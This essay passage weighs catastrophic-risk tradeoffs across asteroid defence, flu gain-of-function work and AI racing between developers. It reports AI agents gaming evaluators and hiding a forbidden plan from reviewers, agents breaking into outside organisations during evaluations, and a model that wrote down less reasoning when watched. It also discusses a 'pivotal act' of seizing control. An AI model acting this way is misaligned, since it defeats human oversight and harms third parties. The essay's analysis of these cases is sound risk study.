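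Sagan and Ostro also thought that waiting had almost no downside. A survey with six telescopes could find more than 95% of the dangerous asteroids within 30 years for $300 million, and would probably give decades of warning before an impact. Governments could build a defence then, with better technology. Sagan and Ostro therefore supported the survey and opposed the weapons. They admitted that this plan would not work for comets from the outer solar system, which could make up a quarter of the danger and might arrive with only months of warning. But they thought a defence against those comets was unaffordable.

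Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* rejects the fear of misuse, with good reason. An attacker would have to wait years for the asteroid to arrive, other countries could track it and push it away, and the damage would not stop at the enemy's border. A government with nuclear weapons has quicker ways to threaten its neighbours. These points largely rule out asteroids as weapons of war. They are a weaker reply to Sagan and Ostro's fear of a fanatic who wants to kill indiscriminately, although he too would have to control a space programme for years. Nobody can show that the chance of misuse is below 1 in 500,000 a year, so the case for waiting is easier to defend than any estimate of it.

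Astronomers have since found more than 90% of the asteroids over a kilometre across, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The survey alone has therefore removed most of the estimated risk, so a deflection system now has less risk to remove.

In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. Sagan and Ostro had set this method aside in 1994 as too weak or too far off. The crash changed the asteroid's speed by less than three millimetres a second. A method this weak is hard to misuse, because an attacker could steer only an asteroid that was already going to pass very close to Earth. With decades of warning, a defender could still use several such crashes to make a small asteroid miss. But an asteroid a kilometre across is over 200 times as massive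 as Dimorphos and might still need nuclear explosives. For asteroids that large, the argument for waiting until astronomers find a threat is as strong as it was in 1994.

### Making influenza more transmissible

By the early 2010s, H5N1 bird flu had killed nearly 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each announced altered strains that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. They wanted to know which changes in wild viruses should alarm health officials. This knowledge was the new capability, meant to improve safety, and the risk they took to gain it was that an altered virus might escape.

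In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated this risk from four infections reported in American high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. The death figures below include a correction from their 2015 erratum.

| Step, for one laboratory in one year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% | 0.2% |
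| The infection then spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if there is one | 20 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 | 1.6 million |

The expected deaths are an average over a very rare disaster and many years in which nobody would die. The top figure also assumes that an altered virus would keep the full 60% fatality rate. Klotz (2019) calculated 8,700 expected deaths in one example and 109 in another, using a different fatality rate for each.

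In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier answered that these estimates ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. None of the recorded infections involved viruses, so he started from a rate of less than one per 70,000 person-years. He then lowered his risk estimate to account for each precaution. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every step in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

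| Fouchier's reason | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Better containment and training | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The vaccine may not work against an altered strain |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Clinical evidence suggests 5 to 8 |
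| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the figure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for the research |

Together these factors cut the risk about three-million-fold. Fouchier concluded that his laboratory, with ten workers, would start an outbreak less than once every 33 billion years.

Multiplying the factors like this is right only if the precautions fail independently, and one mistake can defeat most of them. In all three accidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recently made public, staff had moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. Drugs and quarantine don't help if nobody knows there has been an exposure. If just one potential infection in a thousand bypasses every precaution, the precautions can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of a thousand, however well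 they work the rest of the time. Dividing Lipsitch and Inglesby's range by a thousand leaves between 2 and 1,600 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier also concluded too much from the lack of viral infections. By a standard statistical rule, if no accidents occur in *n* years, the yearly rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years this is about 0.15%, close to the original estimate of 0.2%. But Fouchier was right that a specially built laboratory should be safer than an average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that impartial assessors should allow for that.

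The risk also depends on how many laboratories do this work. Klotz counted 14 working on such viruses in 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, those 14 laboratories would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic within a decade. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory accident in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then quadruples the result to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

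#### Whether the benefits are large enough

Fouchier points out that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This means there is a large natural risk to reduce, but it doesn't show that the research reduces it. A natural pandemic has about a 3% chance of starting in any year. If laboratory and natural pandemics are equally deadly, each year of a laboratory's work has to remove 0.3% of one year's natural risk to break even under Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate of laboratory risk, and 3% under their high one. The benefit could build up over many years because knowledge lasts, but so could the risk that someone will use published results to recreate the virus.

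Supporters say a list of dangerous mutations helps officials decide which wild strains to contain first. American officials sent teams to Cambodia partly because of mutations that the ferret experiments identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody knows whether those strains were more dangerous than others. A mutation can have a large effect in one strain and none in another. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, so officials relying on that sign might have watched the wrong strain.

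Fouchier's claim that his viruses are adapted to ferrets makes this worse, because if the viruses are less dangerous to people, the experiments are also less useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of such experiments produce strains that are dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter of the original estimate, which is still high, but officials who use the results to rank wild viruses would focus on strains that are mild in people three times out of four.

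The money could also go to safer work, such as surveillance, vaccine development and other flu research. Lipsitch and Inglesby say the experiments should have to beat these alternatives. The proposed experiments do badly by this standard, mainly because their supporters have not shown that such experiments have improved anyone's predictions. Lipsitch and Inglesby also want the risk assessed by people without a stake in the result, which rules out Fouchier, who disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent.

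The US government has moved towards the same conclusion. In 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017 and began reviewing projects case by case. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready.

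The government released that policy in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving specified dangerous results and could seriously harm society. The government can fund a project that only might fall into this category after a study of its risks and benefits and a review by an independent body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

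A flat ban on funding implies that no experiment in the category could pass the net-risk test, while the review of borderline projects applies something like that test. Neither can prevent work funded by other governments or private companies, unless the institution doing it also depends on American money.

### Stopping rivals with the first powerful AI

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a "pivotal act", in which a careful team would build the first very powerful AI and use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea, gave the example of an AI that destroys the world's advanced AI chips, though he meant it as a stand-in for whatever the real act would be. The idea is attractive because the team would only need an AI it could trust with a single task, which might be easier to build than one it could trust to run the world.

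A pivotal act looks better when the baseline risk is higher. If rivals have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and the act would end that danger, the team could accept almost any combination of initial risk and misuse risk totaling less than 50%. So the people most frightened of their rivals have the most reason to attempt something drastic. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the team that most overestimates its rivals' recklessness and its own AI's reliability is the most likely to act.

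In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. If a company plans to disable other projects by force, its rivals have a reason to hurry, hide their work and refuse to cooperate on safety. The company's employees may also find it harder to trust colleagues who are willing to impose their will on everyone else.

Suppose that rivals have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a team has a 50% chance of building a powerful AI first and cutting the danger to 5%. The plan then lowers the average danger to 10%. But if the rivals learn of it and hurry, so that the danger from them rises to 25%, the average returns to 15%, the same as if the team had done nothing. These figures leave out the chance that the team's own AI will fail.

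Critch also argued that the developer of the first powerful AI would not have to act alone. It could show governments its evidence of danger and let them stop the other projects lawfully. A defender of pivotal acts can reply that governments may be too slow or may want the AI for themselves, but this reply was stronger when few politicians took the danger seriously. Yudkowsky himself now campaigns for governments to enforce a ban.

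Misuse is an even harder problem. An AI that could shut down every rival laboratory could probably disable armies and courts too, and nobody outside the team could stop it. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that Yudkowsky's research institute was planning a coup when it planned to build an AI and carry out a pivotal act. Shapira thought Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced. But an intention to consult others later does not limit misuse, and a team that was already ahead would have little need to keep to it.

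### Using AI to make AI safer

A less drastic plan is to have AI systems do alignment research. Bostrom argues for pausing after AGI arrives partly because researchers could use the finished system to speed up their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a modest version of this at Anthropic on ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

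For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and submitted the model to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly fallen. The agents saw their scores and one another's results but not the test questions, and another test was kept hidden from them. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

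The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on their own ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts, so its success was partly luck. The result is therefore better evidence that the agents can do cheap trial and error than that they have good judgement. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could afford far more of this work than before.

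Chen and colleagues also had one Claude model train an early version of a slightly more capable one. In about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence that each generation of AI could help align the next. But the score covered only the ten faults, and it came from the same kind of audit the agent was trying to get the model to score better on.

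How much this lowers existential risk depends on how much of the danger comes from faults that already have good tests. If a fault has no test, an agent has no score to improve. A powerful AI might have a fault that no one studied because it was too rare or minor in earlier models, or one that appears only over days of independent work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could fail even if the AI doing it did not intend to sabotage it. Much alignment research involves questions that people cannot easily check, so automated work could look convincing and still contain a critical mistake. Developers would then launch a dangerous system believing it was safe. Suppose that sound research lowers the risk of a catastrophe from 15% to 5%, but that research with a hidden mistake raises it to 40%, because developers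 trust it and build something stronger. If the chance of a mistake is 20%, the average risk is 12%, and most of the benefit is lost. If the chance of a mistake is above about 29%, the research raises the risk of a catastrophe overall.

A monitor also caught the agents in Anthropic's study trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

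In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation went far beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up wrongly.

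Evaluations are a safety capability, since they let a company find out what a model can do before releasing it. These breaches show that testing carries an initial risk, which grows with the model's abilities and depends on how well the company isolates the model. They aren't a reason to stop testing, because an untested model could do the same things after release, when far more people would be using it. Companies may be able to improve isolation without reducing performance much. When Chen and colleagues took away their agents' internet access, they detected no loss of performance, though they tried this in only one run.

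### Whether safety work can make failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety research may not lower total risk even when it works. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

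They think AI may be in the same position. They assume that a safety failure, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen sooner or later, and that it will be worse if AI is more powerful by then. If these assumptions hold, safety work makes the outcome worse by postponing the first failure until AI is more powerful, so people should not do it.

Anthropic's ten faults show how this might happen. A company will struggle to sell a model that lies to customers or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. If automated researchers remove those faults, they also prevent early failures that might have alarmed the public. The company can then sell the model and raise money for a stronger one, which may have a fault that nobody knows how to test for.

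An optimist can answer that failure is not certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of a failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, there is an 81% chance that it never happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving this quickly. Every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or equipment, and near-perfect safety requires a precision that destruction does not. Even if AI's power to protect grew as fast as its power to harm, the balance would fluctuate, and later lapses would do more damage. These points make perfect safety unlikely for systems whose power grows without limit. But if people stop at some level of power, failure is not certain, and a capability that makes AI safer can still lower total risk.

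The argument holds even without certainty. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. If the early failure is certain without a safety measure and would end the danger, a measure that permits further growth is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 99% of the later failures, which few measures do.

But an early failure may not end the danger. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. If we save the village, the first successful attack will be on the town and will kill more people, but saving the village is still right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that we can't be sure of later AI disasters, and that an early one might lead people to prevent them. Much then depends on what people do after the early failure. If there is an even chance that developers carry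 on to the million-death failure anyway, withholding the safety measure leads to 510,000 expected deaths, and the measure only has to prevent about half of the later failures to match that. OpenAI paused some of its training after the 2026 breaches, which suggests that small failures can slow developers, but nobody yet knows whether even a large one would stop them for good.

Not all safety work resembles chalk. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures to limit harm, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI might spread, provided they don't encourage faster development. They also concede that handles fixed to the cliff could be worth having, because the climber can use them to slow a fall as well as to climb. Training that only makes a model pleasant enough to sell is more like chalk, while a shutdown system that works on stronger models is more like a handle, as are defences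 outside the AI, such as secure computer networks.

Whether research lowers total risk depends on what a company does with it. Using a new method to repair models already in use makes people safer, but treating it as permission to train a much stronger model may not. Regulators could therefore require separate evidence about the stronger model before training begins. Cappelen and colleagues suggest considering policies such as bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware. Their argument does not justify neglecting safety while building larger systems, because the first accident after a sudden jump in power could be fatal.

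## Testing the claim that a less careful developer would act anyway

A company may accept that its next model would be dangerous and still build it, because it believes a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. The company is then comparing the risk of its own model with the risk of the rival's. If the rival's model would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and its own 10%, the company can claim to be halving the danger, even though few people would accept a 10% risk if no rival were going to build the model.

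An arms dealer can also say that if he doesn't sell to a warlord, somebody else will. Sometimes he is right, so the argument needs checking in each case.

### The case for joining a dangerous race

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the best-known company to rely on this argument. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, its founding thesis has two parts. The first is that careful developers should be at the front because powerful AI is coming whether or not they are there. The second is that their competing on safety will lead rivals to improve their own safety.

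Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) compares people supervising a system smarter than themselves to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It also argues for building such systems, because researchers can do much of the necessary safety work only on the most capable models. In September 2026 Anthropic's Sarah Heck put the point more bluntly, saying "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, included the remark in a list of complaints about the company, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

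Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a weaker claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that a "Race to the Top" means showing that careful practices are possible and letting competition spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also to some extent for others. If he is right, a company can improve safety somewhat without being in the lead.

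He also argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. This is a fair objection to treating every developer's risk as the same, but it doesn't show that adding another developer lowers the total risk.

The argument from rivals can also hold for each company without holding for all of them together. Suppose five companies are racing, and each correctly believes that the other four would continue without it. No single company can stop the race by leaving, but the race would end if all five left. People who reason alike often make the same choice, so a founder should also ask what would happen if every cautious person who heard the argument started a company.

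### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, *x*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions affect that chance, so nine careful teams give no protection if a tenth wins by taking fewer precautions.

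A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with an *e* of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win with safety *s*, it can expect a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it must keep slightly more than Δ less safety than the leader, for a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

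*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to win by cutting corners. If the lead is 0.3 and the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. If it is 0.3 or less, the leader can maintain complete safety.

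The formula uses the runner-up's enmity, so even a well-meaning leader has to cut its own precautions if it wants to stay ahead of a hostile rival. It could instead keep them and accept defeat. If the leader in the first example kept complete safety whatever happened, and the runner-up knew this, the runner-up could win with safety of almost 0.7. The risk would then be about 30% instead of 70%. In a close race between two teams, the model implies the opposite of Heck's slogan, because the team that is willing to come second makes the world safer. This advantage can disappear if a third team is close behind the runner-up, since those two would then race each other.

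The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table shows the average risk of disaster if the leader is always as careful as the runner-up's incentives allow. It assumes that each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the largest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
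|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the danger because they narrow the expected gap between the leader and the runner-up, and enmity raises it because runners-up will risk more to avoid losing. The risks are also higher if taking chances matters more than skill. For example, if skill ranges only from 0 to 1, two fully hostile, fully informed teams have an average risk of 67%, compared with 42% in the table.

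*Racing to the precipice* finds that information about the teams' skill raises risk, a result its abstract calls surprising. A team that knows its rival is close behind also knows that it must hurry, whereas a team that doesn't know any team's skill, including its own, can't tell whether dropping a precaution would change the result.

These results have exceptions. When nobody knows anyone's skill, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest possible skill, *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity. If μ is 2 and enmity is 0.5, four teams all choose complete safety, so going from two teams to four adds no danger. When teams know only their own skill and it ranges from 0 to 1, a third team slightly lowers the risk if enmity is below one in seven. The best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, and barely hostile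 teams use much of that advantage to be safer. More knowledge can also lower the risk. With two teams, skill from 0 to 1 and enmity of 0.5, the average risk is 56% if each knows only its own skill but 42% if both know everything.

The model leaves out the best reason for Anthropic's strategy, which is that a careful developer can influence other developers and regulation. In the model, teams cannot copy one another's safety methods, and no government regulates them. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but businesses may prefer to buy from a developer whose AI models are reliable. Still, it shows how a company can make a race more dangerous without acting recklessly, by being good enough to worry the leader.

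### Four tests for an entrant

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a careful developer stays out of the race. If it enters, suppose it has a chance *q* of building the decisive system, which would carry a risk *a*, and that the rivals' system would carry a risk *r*′ if they won instead. Entry lowers the total risk if

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*r*′ < *r*.

Suppose *r* is 20%, the entrant's own risk is 10%, and the entrant has a 30% chance of winning. If its rivals behave as they would have without it, entry lowers the total risk to 17%. That result depends on the answers to four questions.

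The claim depends on whether the rivals would have arrived as soon without the newcomer. If they would have needed two more years, they could have used that time for safety research. If that research would have lowered their risk to 16%, the newcomer's entry at 17% makes things worse. At the 0.1% a year assumed earlier, the background hazard over two years is only about 0.2%, which is too small to change this.

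**Does entry speed rivals up?** In this example, entry does more harm than good if it makes rivals hurry enough to raise their risk from 20% to more than about 24%.

**Does the entrant change its rivals' conduct or the law?** If its example or lobbying lowers the rivals' risk to 15%, the total risk falls to 13.5%, and most of that benefit comes from the rivals' systems being safer.

The 10% figure assumes that the careful developer would hold off launching if its tests went badly. If it would launch anyway whenever a rival was close, its own risk might also be 20%, in which case its entry would not reduce the risk.

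Nobody can measure these quantities, but the questions are easier to investigate than whether a company is sincere. A founder who sincerely fears AI may still fail all four tests.

### Whether OpenAI's entry made the race worse

OpenAI provides an early test of this claim. The 2017 LessWrong essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* pointed out that DeepMind, later part of Google, had once been well ahead of everyone else. With that lead, it could have stopped to check its work before doing something very dangerous. The founders of OpenAI wanted to make AI safer, but they created a credible competitor. If each company feared the other would release a dangerous system first, both might skip safety work to get ahead. OpenAI also planned to publish its results, which could help developers who cared less about safety.

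The essay adds that OpenAI could do harm even if its early work had nothing to do with superintelligence. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large donor to AI safety, had just given OpenAI the biggest grant it had ever made, larger than the combined total of its recent grants to four organisations concerned with long-run AI risks. The grant also took up the time of the project's director, who joined OpenAI's board.

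One less worried commenter, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, said that the systems of the time struggled with fairly simple language tasks, and expected developers to become much more careful as they got closer to AGI. Another was more afraid that states or criminals would deliberately build a dangerous superintelligence while researchers raced to build defences against it. In that case, a careful developer might need to be in the lead even if this sped up development.

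Defenders of OpenAI can also say that DeepMind's lead was not guaranteed to last. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so other companies could have built on it. A company with no competitors might have grown careless, and nobody outside Google would have had much power to restrain it. OpenAI also employed people like Christiano, whose work on training from human feedback became useful throughout the industry.

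The critics were right about competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to announce its own chatbot. The critics are less convincing about what would have happened without OpenAI, because the technique was public, computers were getting cheaper, and investors had an obvious reason to fund another competitor. OpenAI probably made the race start sooner, but nobody knows whether by one year or ten. That uncertainty doesn't excuse the founders, because they had to show that their entry would lower the risk.

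Anthropic faces the same criticism. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September because he saw Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and thought the company was doing its best, but said it had no plan yet to align a superintelligence. Two companies that each fear the other's lead are close to the most dangerous case in the model.

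### Whether careful developers improve their rivals or the law

There is better evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals' conduct. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks that tied safeguards to what a model could do. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, quickly said his company would do the same.

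Companies adopt each other's promises more readily than the practices behind them. Mowshowitz welcomed the promise to give evaluators full access, but he says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not kept it, partly to protect trade secrets. He also points out that Anthropic is racing both to make AI safer and to build superintelligence, and that its rivals have to keep up in both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety standards are too low.

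Amodei answers such critics with a list of decisions that set Anthropic back. He says the company had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protection against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them to a few partners for defence. He thinks the delay probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons also block many harmless requests from biologists, and competitors use this to sell their own models. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt the company a lot, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them.

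The record on legislation is mixed too. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and that the company argued for a stronger version. But a federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 would have overridden parts of state law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objects that the federal standards offered in return were too weak.

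Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and that the company would narrow the part on state law. He said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model that lacked adequate safeguards. Amodei later wrote in an essay that federal law should mostly set a minimum, which states could exceed. That is a better position, but the draft shows why outsiders should judge a company by the bills it circulates as well as its essays.

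### Promises to stop

A careful developer is supposed to be willing to stop where a careless one would continue. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than it could keep safe. The company removed this promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that a company does not make the world safer by pausing while everyone else continues.

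Kaplan's reasoning repeats the founding argument. Someone who builds dangerous AI because rivals would build it anyway has the same reason not to stop when it proves dangerous. A promise to pause is therefore least reliable when the race is close, which is when the danger from racing is highest. *Tech Trenches* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew the promise, though the blog does not claim that the rise in value caused the withdrawal.

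The new policy has some merit. A rigid promise might have forced Anthropic to stop while less careful companies took its customers and staff, which would have reduced its influence. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, which leaves room for a pause when it has one. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version also requires risk reports every three to six months and gives the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and a separate trust a say in large advances. It lists what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks every developer should have to do. But Anthropic can change any of this, and Mowshowitz concludes that the document is a plan and that its main safeguard is trust in the company.

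OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, now allow it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause somewhat stricter than the paraphrase by Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who describes it as permission to cut corners whenever someone else does.

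Even so, the company that wanted to release a model would be doing the checking itself. If two companies each have such a clause, a lapse by a third can lower the standards of both. For example, OpenAI could relax its rules because the third company had none, and Anthropic would then face two competitors with weaker safeguards instead of one.

Amodei still says Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would recognise that moment or act on it. The statement would be easier to test if Anthropic named in advance the results that would change its mind.

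### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended parts of their programmes after the breaches that came to light in July 2026. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's post of 31 August, and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Associated Press give the details up to the end of September. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes a further delay.

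| Developer and date announced | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises | It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
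| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards | It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic, 30 November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Some releases postponed |

OpenAI held back its largest planned run and later shelved a finished model that had not reliably stayed within its authority during internal tests. It did both even though rivals could have gained from the delays, which disproves the claim that competition makes stopping impossible.

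But the August pauses were short, and both companies released stronger models within days of reporting or ending them. The pauses also followed accidents, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop because of a warning sign before anything went wrong. Rodriguez adds that Astra recognised safety tests as tests about half the time, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. If that is right, the pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security but did not settle the most important question, whether Astra was safe.

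Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that it is willing to stop, because Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. According to Rojas, the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. After training a model that advances its capabilities, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to help develop a more powerful one.

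Six weeks is still a small part of any reasonable estimate of the time needed. In several of Bostrom's calculations, the best pause after AGI arrived was longer than a year. Anthropic's delay also came before the most expensive part of the work, when stopping wastes less money. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model and then finds it untrustworthy will face a harder choice.

Pausing may also set a company back further as AI takes over more of the research. A one-month pause puts a company about a month behind if people do all the work, but if a rival's AI systems make its research three times as fast, the company falls behind by three months of progress at the old pace. The rival might then use its better models to speed up further. Voluntary pauses could therefore become rarer as the systems become more dangerous, unless everyone has to stop at once.

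### The same argument between states

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". In the race model, this is an enmity of 1, which means that a country regards a rival's safe success as no better than a catastrophe and so will accept almost any risk to win.

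Many people have good reasons to fear China winning the AI race. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of that race, explains Amodei's worry that an authoritarian state could use AI to watch everyone and make its power permanent. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe. A unilateral American pause might raise the total risk if China would build superintelligence soon afterward and its government would use it to impose such a dictatorship.

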